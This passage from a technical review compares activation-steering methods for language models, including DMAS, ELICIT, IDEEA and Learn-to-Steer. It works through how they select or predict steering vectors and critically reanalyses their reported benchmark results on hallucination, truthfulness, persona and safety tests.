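| POPE accuracy, GQA (%) | LLaVA 1.5 | 78.33 | 85.27 | 85.27 (ICT) |
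| POPE accuracy, GQA (%) | QwenVL | 77.47 | 84.40 | 83.28 (ICT) |
| CHAIR, sentences with an invented object (%, lower is better) | LLaVA 1.5 | 51.0 | 30.8 | 35.8 (VTI) |
| CHAIR, mentioned objects that are invented (%, lower is better) | LLaVA 1.5 | 15.2 | 11.4 | 11.1 (VTI and DECO) |

DMAS improves on the unsteered model in every test, but several other methods score close to it and some score higher. On POPE with MSCOCO images, both ICT and VAF (86.90) score higher than DMAS when applied to LLaVA. On the position questions in MME, also with LLaVA, DAMO scored 143.33 and DMAS scored 133.33.

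Small differences on MME mean little. Each of the four subtasks has 60 questions, two for each of 30 images. A subtask's score is the percentage of correct answers plus the percentage of images with both answers correct, so a single mistake can lower it by 5 points. The 6.66-point lead over DAMO amounts to one or two questions.

The size of the MME gain also depends on the baseline. Yin and colleagues highlight a gain of 94.66 points over an unsteered score of 565.33. But when they compare ways of picking the next token, the unsteered LLaVA model scores 604.99 if it always takes the most probable one. DMAS scores 659.99 under the same rule, a gain of 55 points. When the model picks tokens partly at random, the gain is 17 points.

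The gains were smaller in newer models. On MME, DMAS raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 698.33 to 718.33 and InternVL3's from 698.33 to 713.33. The share of sentences with an invented object fell from 47.4 to 43.2 percent in Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4 to 26.4 percent in InternVL3.

### How much DMAS gains from choosing

Removing one vector at a time shows what each contributes in LLaVA. On CHAIR, 51.0 percent of sentences contained an invented object without steering, 42.4 percent with only the visual vector, 34.2 percent with only the truthfulness vector and 30.8 percent with both. On the hardest POPE questions for GQA images, accuracy was 75.08 percent without steering, 81.40 with only the visual vector, 81.67 with only the truthfulness vector and 81.70 with both, so the visual vector, which involves no choice, gave 95 percent of the total gain by itself.

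The truthfulness vector matters more on CHAIR, but this doesn't show that choosing it for each prompt matters. Tests of image description normally give the model the same instruction for every image. DMAS selects by text alone, so it would then retrieve the same vector for all 500 images. POPE's questions all ask whether some object is present, so DMAS probably retrieves the same vector for most of them too.

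MME is a better test of selection because it has four kinds of question. Yin and colleagues compared retrieval with a single fixed vector that combined all the truthfulness vectors. Retrieval did better on all four subtasks in both models, and the fixed vector lowered QwenVL's position score below its unsteered level. This is the most direct evidence for selection in either system, but it is modest because each subtask has only 60 questions. The combined vector is also not necessarily the best single vector, and finding that one would require a separate search over strengths and heads.

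The variety of questions in the bank also matters. When the researchers built it from POPE questions only, LLaVA's colour score on MME fell from 173.33 to 153.33 and its position score from 133.33 to 123.33. A bank built from PHD, another varied dataset, matched the original on all four subtasks. Yin and colleagues treat these results as support for retrieval, but a single vector fitted to varied questions might also beat one fitted only to questions about whether objects exist. The amount of data mattered much less. With a quarter of the original data, the total MME score fell by 5 points, a drop that a single question can cause.

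### Trained selectors

Retrieval by similarity assumes that similar prompts need similar vectors. A trained selector can instead learn from the results of steering. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, built one for models that write out long chains of reasoning. When an attempt has gone wrong, the goal is to correct it by steering the model toward a different reasoning strategy.

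The stored directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few of its 65,536 directions. Fang and colleagues looked for directions that each promote one of five strategies: restating the problem, planning, going back to fix a mistake, checking by another method, and trying out an assumption. First, they kept directions that raise the probability of words typical of a strategy, such as "another" for checking by another method. Then they steered with each remaining direction and had a language model judge whether the strategy became more common. They put the three best directions for each strategy in the bank, 15 in all.

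To choose among them, they trained a router made of two small networks. One turns the model's current state, taken from the last token so far, into a vector, and the other does the same for each stored direction. The score of a direction f in context x is the dot product of the two results:

score(x, f) = E_c(x) · E_f(f)

The router uses the direction with the highest score. Its training data come from 4,919 mathematics problems. For each wrong attempt, the researchers steered with a candidate direction, generated eight continuations and counted how many reached the right answer. Directions that led to correct answers became positive examples, and training raised their scores relative to the others. The labels are therefore based on whether a direction worked, which a topic or cluster number can't guarantee.

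The tests started with wrong attempts by two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama. Without steering, adding the word "wait" to make the model continue corrected 18 percent of Qwen3's wrong attempts on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 5 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Using the router and its directions corrected 24 and 12 percent. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, the share corrected rose from 21 to 33 percent on MATH500 and from 6 to 12 percent on GPQA. The gains on GPQA are encouraging because the router was trained only on mathematics.

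It is unclear how much of this is due to the router, because Fang and colleagues did not compare it with choosing randomly among the 15 directions or always using the best one. Every test case also began with a wrong answer, so the test could not measure how often steering turns correct answers into wrong ones. In normal use nobody knows which attempts are wrong, so correct ones would be steered too. If a model gets 80 percent of questions right, correcting 12 percent of its errors adds 2.4 percentage points, but spoiling 3 percent of its correct answers would cancel that gain.

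ELICIT (*ELICIT*, by Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ELICIT*) deals with this danger by sometimes using no vector at all.

Its bank holds task vectors. To make one, the researchers gave a model a prompt with 16 worked examples of a task and saved the activation at the last token. Adding that activation at a strength of 2 partly reproduces the effect of the examples without the long prompt. The bank has 200 vectors, made from ten prompts for each of 20 tasks. Each vector is stored with its prompt and the layer where that task's vectors work best.

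The selector is a small language model trained on 10,000 examples to predict whether a new question matches a stored prompt. If the best match scores below a threshold, ELICIT does not steer the model. Otherwise it takes the ten best matches and chooses the layer by a vote among them. The trained selector scored 0.96 on area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, while simple distances between the question's embedding and the stored vectors scored at most 0.28. This result is not evidence against DMAS, which compares questions with other questions.

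Across the 20 tasks, ELICIT raised average accuracy from 31.2 to 43.5 percent in Llama 3 8B and from 28.2 to 43.7 percent in Mistral 7B. Putting 16 examples in the prompt did better, at 55.2 and 53.0 percent, but used many times more text. When the bank contained only mathematics vectors, Mistral's mathematics score rose from 2.6 to 21.3 percent. Its scores in other areas hardly changed, so the threshold kept those vectors from being used on most other questions.

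Wang and colleagues also tested five tasks that were missing from the bank. Average accuracy rose in all four models, but accuracy on one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, fell in all four, including a drop from 72.0 to 63.4 percent in Llama 3. A selector that works well on familiar tasks can still find what looks like a good match when no stored vector is suitable.

### The cost of wrong choices

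Whether a bank pays off depends on how often the selector is right and on what its mistakes cost. Let p be the share of prompts that get the right vector. Let g be the average gain over the single vector when the choice is right, and l the average loss when it is wrong. Then

net gain = pg − (1 − p)l

Setting this to zero gives p(g + l) = l, so the bank breaks even at

p = l/(g + l)

Suppose the right vector gains 6 points and a wrong one loses 3. A selector then breaks even if it is right 3/9, or one third, of the time. Choosing at random among four vectors is right a quarter of the time, so it loses 0.75 points on average (0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 3 = −0.75). A selector that is right half the time gains 1.5 points on average.

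The same formula gives the three-in-four threshold in the earlier example of safe answers, where g = 8 and l = 24.

Both g and l must be measured relative to the single vector. Suppose the single vector gains 4 points over the unsteered model. In the example with four vectors, the right vector then gains 10 points over the unsteered model and a wrong one gains 1. Random choice gains 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1 = 3.25 points, which looks like a success but is 0.75 points less than the single vector gains.

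Falling back to the single vector when the selector is unsure can improve the result without a better selector. With g = 6 and l = 3 as before, a selector that is right on 40 percent of prompts gains 0.6 points if its choice is always used. Suppose it is right 60 percent of the time on the half of the prompts where it is most confident, and 20 percent of the time on the rest. Using the bank only for the confident half, and the single vector otherwise, gains 0.5 × (0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 3) = 1.2 points. The ideal threshold is the break-even value, so the chosen vector should be used when its probability of being right is above one in three. This works only if the selector's probabilities are accurate, which has to be checked on new prompts.

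Some mistakes are usually worse than others, so it helps to measure every vector on every group and record the results in a grid. Suppose that, compared with using a single vector for every prompt, the right vector for a safe answer gains 6 points, refusing a medical question loses 3, and using the medical vector on a criminal request loses 20. If r is the probability that a request is criminal, the refusal vector gains 6r − 3(1 − r) = 9r − 3 points on average, and the medical vector gains 6(1 − r) − 20r = 6 − 26r. The medical vector is worth using only if r is below 0.23, and the refusal vector only if r is above 0.33. Between those values the single vector is the best choice, even though the request is more likely to be medical.

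## Matching clusters of wanted and unwanted activations

IDEEA (Wang and colleagues, September 2026) clusters the wanted and unwanted activations separately. Its cluster centres are therefore ordinary activations, which a selector can compare directly with the model's current activation. This makes selection easier than with a bank built from activation differences.

Clustering the wanted and unwanted activations separately also discards the information about which texts were paired, so IDEEA has to match wanted clusters to unwanted ones using only their geometry.

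### How IDEEA builds its directions

Like ITI, IDEEA steers the outputs of selected attention heads. It builds a small bank at each of them:

1. Record the head's activations on texts that show the behaviour and on texts that do not.
2. Run K-means on the wanted activations and again on the unwanted ones, with the same number of clusters, n. Repeat each run from ten random starts and keep the tightest result.
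3. Match every unwanted centre to a different wanted centre, and subtract the unwanted centre from the wanted one. This gives n directions.
4. While the model writes, choose one of the n directions at each head and add it to the head's output.

With one cluster on each side, the only direction is the mean difference, and the method reduces to ITI.

Let uᵢ be the unwanted centres and w_m(i) the wanted centre that a matching m assigns to uᵢ. The directions are

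vᵢ = w_m(i) − uᵢ

IDEEA uses the matching that gives the highest average cosine between vᵢ and vⱼ over all i ≠ j. For n clusters, there are n! possible matchings. Wang and colleagues used two to six clusters, so there were at most 720 matchings and they could check them all. Ten clusters would have about 3.6 million.

For larger numbers of centres, the method uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the best total score without trying every assignment. The algorithm needs a fixed score for each possible pair of centres. An average cosine doesn't provide one, because how well a direction agrees with the others depends on how the other centres are matched, so the result is only an approximation.

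### A worked matching

Suppose a head has unwanted centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and wanted centres at (2, 2) and (4, 3). There are two matchings:

| Wanted centre for (0, 0) | Wanted centre for (4, 0) | Directions | Cosine | Sum of squared lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (4, 3) | (2, 2) and (0, 3) | 0.71 | 17 |
| (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (4, 3) and (−2, 2) | −0.14 | 33 |

IDEEA picks the matching with a cosine of 0.71. Both matchings have the same average direction, (1, 2.5), which is also the single vector if the clusters are equally large. Any matching would have this average, because its directions add up to the sum of the wanted centres minus the sum of the unwanted ones. The matching only determines how that total is divided among the clusters.

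The single vector moves (0, 0) to (1, 2.5) and (4, 0) to (5, 2.5), which leaves each point about 1.1 from the wanted centre that IDEEA matched to it. The matched directions move each point exactly to its centre.

The last column of the table shows what the matching rule favours. The squared length of the total is

|Σvᵢ|² = Σ|vᵢ|² + 2 Σ_{i<j} vᵢ·vⱼ

The left side is the same for every matching, so the matching with the largest dot products between directions also moves the centres the least. Cosines ignore length, so they can favour a different matching, but the two rules often agree, as they do here. If IDEEA used dot products, the Hungarian algorithm would be exact, because each pair of centres would add a fixed amount, its squared distance, to the total.

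Preferring similar directions makes sense when one vector is enough. In the earlier example of cooking and legal prompts, the unwanted centres were (0, 0) and (10, 10), and the wanted centres were (1, 0) and (11, 10). The best matching gives both pairs of centres the direction (1, 0), so the method correctly produces a single vector even though the activations form two clusters.

The same preference can defeat the purpose of the bank. In the example of safe answers, criminal requests need a push of (4, 0) and medical questions need (0, 4). If the criminal requests are centred at (0, 0) and the medical questions at (2, −2), their wanted centres are (4, 0) and (2, 2). The two directions in the correct matching have a cosine of 0. The wrong matching gives both clusters the direction (2, 2), with a cosine of 1, so IDEEA would choose it. Every prompt would then get the old compromise vector, which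 here takes criminal requests to the medical target and medical questions to the refusal target.

Anyone with contrastive pairs can check for this mistake by counting how often the two texts of a pair fall in matched clusters. If most pairs don't, the matching based on geometry is wrong, and the counts can help find a better one.

### Choosing a direction

Wang and colleagues tried two selectors, neither of which needs training. The nearest-cluster selector uses the direction of the cluster whose centre is closest to the head's current activation. The min-perp selector uses the direction with the highest cosine similarity to that activation, so that steering turns it as little as possible.

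These rules can select different directions. Suppose the current activation is (4, 1) and the stored directions are (2, 2) and (0, 3). The closest centre is (4, 0), so the nearest-cluster rule adds (0, 3) and reaches (4, 4), which is 1 away from the matched wanted centre. The activation has a cosine of 0.86 with (2, 2) and 0.24 with (0, 3), so min-perp adds (2, 2) and reaches (6, 3), which is 2 away from that same centre.

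Unlike distances between points, min-perp also depends on where the origin is. If all activations at a head share a large common component, they point in roughly the same direction, and min-perp may choose the same steering direction for nearly every prompt. It would then be equivalent in practice to using a single vector at that head. Recording how often the choice changes between prompts is worthwhile, because selection can't cause any gain if the choice never changes.

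### Results on TruthfulQA

The main test covers six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the questions into five parts, chose the settings on four, scored the fifth, and rotated until every part had served as the test. Keeping the test questions separate is important for a fair comparison because IDEEA has an extra setting, the number of clusters, which gives it more chances to fit those questions by luck.

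The strongest competing method is SEA, from *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024). SEA projects activations onto directions that vary strongly with truthful examples and weakly with untruthful ones. Wang and colleagues class it as independent of the input because it uses the same projection for every prompt, but the resulting change depends on the activation being projected. For example, projecting onto the horizontal axis moves (3, 1) by (0, −1) and (3, −2) by (0, 2). SEA's steering therefore varies with the prompt, without clusters or a selector.

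The table reports truth-times-info scores. The nearest-cluster column uses settings chosen on all the questions, so its scores may be slightly too high. Across all methods, choosing settings this way changed the scores by 0.007 on average and by 0.038 at most.

| Model | No steering | ITI | CAA | SEA | IDEEA, min-perp | IDEEA, nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.757 | 0.873 | 0.785 | 0.727 |
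| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.835 | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.785 | 0.798 | 0.841 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.727 | 0.815 | 0.747 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.795 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.294 | 0.271 | 0.572 | 0.529 |

Wang and colleagues report that IDEEA has the best score on four of the six models, but that count combines two versions of the method. Min-perp leads on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and the nearest-cluster version leads on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. SEA scores best on the other two models, by a wide margin on Llama 2.

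The cross-validated average gain over the unsteered model is 34.2 percent for min-perp and 28.5 percent for the nearest-cluster version, compared with 17.4 percent for SEA, 16.2 percent for ITI and 10.8 percent for CAA. These figures average percentage gains across models, so a model with a low starting score can affect them heavily. On Gemma 2 2B, min-perp raises the score from 0.279 to 0.572, a gain of 105 percent, which accounts for about half of the 34.2 percent average.

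Leaving it out changes the order:

| Average gain over no steering | ITI | CAA | SEA | IDEEA, min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, percent | 16.2 | 10.8 | 17.4 | 34.2 |
| Without Gemma 2 2B, percent | 6 | 12 | 21 | 20 |
| Six models, in score | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Without Gemma 2 2B, in score | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

On the five larger models, min-perp and SEA perform about equally, and the nearest-cluster scores in the earlier table also give an average gain of about 20 percent. IDEEA still clearly beats ITI, the method it extends, but its lead over the best alternative comes largely from one small model that SEA failed to improve.

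Wang and colleagues also claim an average gain of 9.9 percent over the best fixed baseline. The gain is about 5 percent when the better version of IDEEA is compared with the best rival on each of the six models, with all methods tuned on all the questions. The higher figure probably comes from a narrower comparison.

The clearest win among the larger models is on Llama 3 8B, where min-perp gained 18 percent and SEA gained 6 percent. Methods without clustering may do as well on this model. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) used the same judge models and reports a gain of about 17 percent from corrections based on control theory. In the same paper, simply adding a vector gained 13 percent but made the answers less informative. CAA gained only 2 percent on this model in Wang and colleagues' test, so a single vector's result evidently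 depends a good deal on how researchers fit and tune it.

### Fewer refusals, slightly more truth

Most of IDEEA's gain comes from models giving informative answers more often. Averaged over the six models, min-perp raised the share of informative answers from 73 to 84 percent and the truth rate from 87 to 90 percent. Gemma 2 2B, which gained the most, gave informative answers to 39 percent of questions without steering and 63 percent with min-perp.

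This is possible because refusals count as true but uninformative. Steering toward truthfulness can push a model into refusing, which Wang and colleagues call the refusal trap. For Llama 2 7B, their main example, 31 percent of answers were refusals under ITI and 8 percent under min-perp.

The unsteered model complicates that account, because it refused even more often than the model steered with ITI:

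| Llama 2 7B | Uninformative answers (%) | Refusals (%) | Uninformative for other reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.0 | 36.5 | 0.5 |
| ITI | 45.1 | 30.6 | 14.5 |
| CAA | 17.0 | 15.4 | 1.6 |
| SEA | 10.9 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| IDEEA, min-perp | 15.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| IDEEA, nearest cluster | 19.8 | 14.4 | 5.4 |

ITI reduced refusals by 6 points but added 14 points of answers that were uninformative in some other way. The pattern was stronger in Llama 3 8B, where ITI cut refusals from 18.7 to 0.3 percent but uninformative answers rose from 20.8 to 27.6 percent.

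Reducing refusals also doesn't require choosing among directions. CAA more than halved refusals on Llama 2 with a single vector, and SEA, using a fixed projection, produced slightly fewer than min-perp. Prompting the model to answer directly might also help, but the TruthfulQA comparison has no prompting baseline.

Llama models seem especially easy to push toward refusing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding refusal directions increased refusals most in a Llama model, moderately in Qwen and least in Gemma. A truthfulness vector that overlaps with such a direction could therefore cause more unwanted refusals in Llama than in the other two.

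Wang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for IDEEA's advantage. They suggest that truthful answers take several forms, such as confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that steering along a single direction tends to lead to whichever form the model produces most readily. In their plots of individual heads, ITI shifts the unwanted activations as a group to one part of the wanted region, while IDEEA spreads them over more of it.

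This evidence is weaker than it looks. For the plots covering all six models, the researchers picked the three heads per model where clustering improved the overlap most, which guaranteed a visible improvement. Good overlap also doesn't show that each prompt reached the right centre. In the example of safe answers, the wrong matching covers both wanted centres perfectly but sends every prompt to the wrong one.

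### Removing the matching

To test whether the matching matters, Wang and colleagues found the unwanted centre and the wanted centre nearest to each activation separately, and used the difference between them as the steering direction. This allows n² directions instead of n. This version scored below the nearest-cluster version on all six models, by 0.033 on average and up to 0.066. On Llama 3 8B it scored 0.663, below the score without steering.

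Matching each unwanted cluster to its nearest wanted centre can send several clusters to the same place. In the worked example, (2, 2) is the nearest wanted centre to both (0, 0) and (4, 0). Its distance from (4, 0) is 2.8, compared with 3 for (4, 3). Both clusters therefore move toward (2, 2), and none moves toward (4, 3). One-to-one matching prevents this.

A further variant also let the number of clusters differ between heads and between the wanted and unwanted sides. It chose each number with the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. For a point whose average distance is a to the rest of its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, the score is

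(b − a) / max(a, b)

A point with a = 1 and b = 3 scores 0.67, and a point midway between clusters scores about 0. Choosing the numbers of clusters this way lowered truth-times-info on all six models, by another 0.041 on average and by 0.086 on Gemma 2 2B. Testing the number of clusters on the actual task worked better, so how well clusters are separated evidently doesn't predict well which steering directions will be useful.

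The evidence on how many clusters to use is mixed. On Llama 2 7B, both versions of IDEEA did best with five or six, and Wang and colleagues report that gains generally grow with the number of clusters and then level off. But when they tuned on all the questions, min-perp did best with two clusters on Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. They also stress that IDEEA beat ITI at every number of clusters on Llama 2, but ITI was a weak baseline there because it did worse than no steering.

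The matching helps the method, but these ablations don't show how much of the gain depends on giving different prompts different directions. None of them keeps the stored directions while removing the choice between them. Using the pool's best direction on every prompt, or choosing one at random, would do this.

### Other goals

Wang and colleagues tried three other goals, all on Llama 3 8B. One test used the dictator game, in which one of two players decides how to divide payoffs between them. The aim was to make the model play as a person with a given trait, without mentioning the trait in the game prompts. To fit the directions, the researchers wrote ten scenarios per trait, such as two coworkers competing for a promotion, and had the model respond in character as someone with the trait and as someone with a contrasting trait.

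The researchers also tried two system prompts without steering. The weak prompt only names the type of person, for example "a competitive person". The strong prompt states the rule such a person would follow, for example to make the gap between the players' payoffs as small as possible. Higher scores, which are regression coefficients, mean that the model's choices fit the trait better:

| Method | Competitive | Averse to inequality | Self-interested | Social welfare | Average gain (%) |
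|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.256 | 0.085 | 0.557 | 0.086 | – |
| ITI | 0.404 | 0.567 | 0.613 | 0.461 | 268.9 |
| CAA | 0.388 | 0.388 | 0.880 | 0.387 | 204.9 |
| SAE steering | 0.300 | 0.188 | 0.447 | 0.225 | 70.4 |
| SEA | 0.385 | 0.107 | 0.737 | 0.194 | 58.7 |
| IDEEA, min-perp | 0.457 | 0.528 | 0.735 | 0.440 | 261.8 |
| IDEEA, nearest cluster | 0.445 | 0.561 | 0.657 | 0.527 | 292.1 |
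| Weak prompt | 0.578 | 0.522 | 0.547 | 0.468 | 271.5 |
| Strong prompt | 0.674 | 0.798 | 0.680 | 0.781 | 459.5 |

(SAE steering adds a direction from a sparse autoencoder.)

The nearest-cluster version has the highest average percentage gain of the steering methods. As on TruthfulQA, percentage gains exaggerate differences on traits that start near zero. The average scores over the four traits are 0.55 for the nearest-cluster version, 0.54 for min-perp, 0.53 for the weak prompt and 0.51 for both ITI and CAA. These differences are small, given standard errors of about 0.03 on each score. Single-vector methods lead on some individual traits, with CAA far ahead on self-interest and ITI marginally ahead on aversion to inequality.

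The strong prompt beats every steering method on three of the four traits. Wang and colleagues treat it as an artificial upper bound because it includes the scoring criterion. That is reasonable for comparing steering methods, but an operator who knows the criterion can also write it into a prompt, so in practice the strong prompt is the baseline to beat. SEA matched IDEEA on five models in the truthfulness test but does badly here, so its success depends on the task.

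On TwinViews, a test of political leaning, min-perp scored 0.506 and the nearest-cluster version scored 0.462. CAA scored 0.456 with a single vector. Min-perp's lead of 0.05 over CAA could be due to chance, since the standard deviation was 0.078 for min-perp and 0.055 for CAA. The unsteered model scored 0.120, and SAE steering scored 0.002.

SAE steering did best on the toxicity test, however. Wang and colleagues fitted the other methods' directions on one collection of safety data and tested them on prompts from another, TET, so the test also measured transfer. They counted only coherent responses that declined the harmful request or redirected it safely. The share of such responses was 74.0 percent without steering and 91.7 percent with SAE steering. The nearest-cluster version came second with 84.7 percent, while min-perp (78.9 percent) did no better than ITI (79.1 percent). Which of the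 two ways of choosing a direction works better therefore depends on the task, and someone using IDEEA would have to test both.

### Steering early heads changes what later heads receive

Wang and colleagues fitted every IDEEA cluster on activations from the unsteered model, but IDEEA steers many heads at once, spread across many layers. Its best TruthfulQA settings steer between 24 and 96 heads. Steering the early heads changes the residual stream, so later heads no longer receive the kind of activation that their clusters describe. The researchers acknowledge this weakness but did not measure it.

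This drift can hurt a method that selects among vectors more than one that uses a single vector. Suppose a later head has unwanted centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and a prompt would normally produce an activation of (1, 0), which is closest to (0, 0). If steering in earlier layers moves the activation to (2.5, 0), the closest centre becomes (4, 0), and the head gets the direction meant for the other cluster. A single vector may also fit less well after such a shift, but the head still gets the same vector.

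Drift can also make steering too strong. Suppose wanted and unwanted activations differ by 4 at one layer, and the next layer passes them on unchanged. The difference measured at the next layer without steering is also 4. Adding the full difference at both layers moves the activation by 8, twice as far as intended.

The known remedy is to fit the layers in order. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) describes a method that fits the change for one layer, then runs the model with that change in place before fitting the next layer. This worked better than fitting all layers at once. In the example, the difference at the next layer would then be 0, so the method would add nothing more there.

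Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that even this can leave a lasting error, because each correction responds only to the difference at the current layer. Their method, which borrows from industrial control systems, also accounts for the error accumulated over earlier layers and how quickly the error is changing.

In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) report a personality experiment that shows how much harm drift can do. They steered Llama 3 8B toward more extraversion, more neuroticism and less agreeableness, applying each trait's vector at a different layer. They compared vectors fitted independently with vectors fitted in sequence. In the sequential method, the training data for each later vector included activations already steered by the earlier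 ones at random strengths. A judge model scored the traits from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is, so lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| Version | Perplexity | Extraversion (aim: higher) | Neuroticism (aim: higher) | Agreeableness (aim: lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Vectors fitted independently | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
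| Vectors fitted in sequence | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |

Fitting the vectors in sequence changed personality much more and damaged the text much less. Drift may not explain all of this difference, because the sequential vectors also overlapped less with each other. Less overlap matters when steering three traits at once but may matter less for IDEEA, whose heads all serve one goal.

IDEEA could use the same remedy by clustering and matching again after each steered layer, but that would make it less convenient. Collecting activations from a 7-billion-parameter model now takes about five minutes on one GPU, and researchers can reuse them for every combination of settings. Fitting the layers in sequence would require another pass for each steered layer, and researchers would have to repeat the whole series for each steering strength, because stronger steering causes more drift.

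A simpler option is to steer at only one layer, as CAA does, but choose among several directions instead of always using the same vector. The earlier layers are then unsteered, so the activation at the chosen layer can differ from the training data only because of the words the model has already written. Wang and colleagues suggest this combination as a next step.

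## Predicting a vector from the prompt alone

Instead of choosing from a bank, a system can compute a new vector from the prompt. *FineSteer* (2026) writes such methods in the general form

v = f(h)

where h is the model's activation on the prompt. The function f might be a trained network, a fixed rule that rescales h, or the slope of a scoring function.

The most direct approach is Learn-to-Steer (L2S), which Parekh and colleagues designed for models that accept both images and text. They first find the right vector for each training prompt, then train a small network to predict it.

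### Finding the vector each prompt needs

The first step, called prompt-to-steer (P2S), appends two completions to the same image and question X. One completion shows the wanted behaviour and the other doesn't. The model processes both texts, and P2S subtracts the activations at the last token of one layer:

z(X) = h(X, wanted completion) − h(X, unwanted completion)

CAA starts in the same way but averages the differences, whereas P2S uses each difference to steer the model on the input it came from. The completions can also vary with the input. For a request about a crime, the wanted completion treats the activity as harmful and the unwanted one as safe. For a question about health, the wanted completion refers the user to a professional and the unwanted one leaves the matter to an AI.

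P2S is an oracle, because nobody supplies these completions in real use. But it needs no training, so it is useful for choosing settings. Parekh and colleagues picked the steering layer by running P2S on 200 training examples and counting the answers that contained words such as "dangerous".

### Training a network to predict it

The L2S network takes the activation at the prompt's last token, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and passes it through 100 hidden units to produce another vector of the same size. It has about 0.8 million parameters. Each output is a weighted sum of 100 learned directions plus a constant, so L2S resembles a bank of 100 directions with a trained rule for mixing them. Parekh and colleagues start training with directions extracted from the P2S vectors, which made the results more consistent.

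Training minimises the average squared distance between the prediction g(h) and the P2S vector:

average of |z(X) − g(h)|²

The researchers also added absolute-error and cosine terms, which helped slightly. Training uses only stored activations, not the language model, so it takes between 10 seconds and about a minute on one GPU.

L2S first runs the model on the prompt without steering. Its network then computes one vector, which L2S adds at a single layer to every token of the answer. Steering therefore can't distort the network's input, so L2S avoids the drift that affects IDEEA's later heads. This order also lets L2S read the prompt at layer 30 and steer at layer 15, as in its safety test. But the vector stays the same for the whole answer, even if the answer changes course.

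### Safety: two behaviours at once

The safety test is a version of the earlier example of safe answers with real data. It used LLaVA-v1.5 and 1,531 questions from MM-SafetyBench. The written questions are harmless, but each image has the name of an activity, such as hacking into someone's bank account, printed at the bottom. Nine of the twelve categories involve illegal or harmful activities, which the model should not help with. The other three concern legal, financial and health advice, where it should recommend an expert.

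A judge model estimated the probability that each answer was unsafe. The unsafe score is the share of answers whose probability exceeds a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 upward. The deferral rate is the share of advice questions whose answers contain a phrase from a fixed list, such as "consult a". A second judge rated quality from 0 to 9. Each method used the greatest strength that lowered quality by less than 10 percent.

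| Method | Unsafe score (lower is better) | Deferral rate | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.276 | 0.250 | 6.92 |
| Random vector | 0.183 | 0.224 | 6.36 |
| Mean of all P2S vectors | 0.161 | 0.329 | 6.61 |
| Refusal vector | 0.089 | 0.276 | 6.42 |
| L2S | 0.082 | 0.395 | 6.56 |
| P2S (oracle) | 0.094 | 0.382 | 6.49 |

The refusal vector is also a single vector, but it comes only from the completions about harmful activities. It made answers about as safe as L2S did, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.75). L2S therefore had no measurable advantage over a well-chosen single vector in preventing harmful answers.

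Of the usable methods, L2S was the best at both preventing harmful answers and increasing referrals to experts. The refusal vector hardly increased referrals and often made the model treat ordinary questions about money as dangerous. The mean of all the vectors produced more referrals but was much worse at preventing harmful answers.

The evidence on referrals comes from few questions. All the published rates are consistent with 76 test questions, which would mean that L2S referred users to an expert 30 times and the refusal vector 21 times. Parekh and colleagues report no significance test for this measure. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, a gap this large would arise by chance about 12 percent of the time. Comparing the methods question by question could give a clearer result.

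A random vector reduced the unsafe score nearly half as much as L2S did. Under the judge's instructions, an answer is unsafe only if it lists several usable steps, so an answer that steering has made vague or irrelevant counts as safe. In one of the failures that Parekh and colleagues show, L2S produced a harmless answer unrelated to the image.

A small bank might work as well as L2S here. P2S vectors were very similar within each type of completion but not across types, and there were only three types: harmful activities, legal or financial advice, and health advice. Three stored vectors and a classifier for the type of request would probably capture most of the benefit, but the researchers did not test this.

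### Hallucination: when the vector contains the answer

The second test used POPE's questions about objects in images, where half the correct answers are yes and half are no. To compute the P2S vectors, Parekh and colleagues made the model begin one answer with "Yes" and another with "No" and let it finish both. They then subtracted the wrong answer's average activation from the right answer's.

POPE has three subsets, which differ in how the absent objects were chosen. The table shows accuracy in percent:

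| Subset | No steering | Random vector | Mean vector | L2S | P2S (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 87.7 | 89.9 |
| Popular | 80.2 | 80.1 | 78.4 | 83.8 | 88.3 |
| Adversarial | 77.0 | 71.2 | 76.2 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

L2S improved accuracy on every subset, while the mean vector lowered it. Parekh and colleagues attribute the mean vector's failure to the variety of objects in the questions. A simpler explanation is that the mean vector is close to zero when half the questions are about objects in the image and half are about absent objects. If w is the activation for "yes" minus the activation for "no", the first kind of question needs roughly w and the second needs roughly −w.

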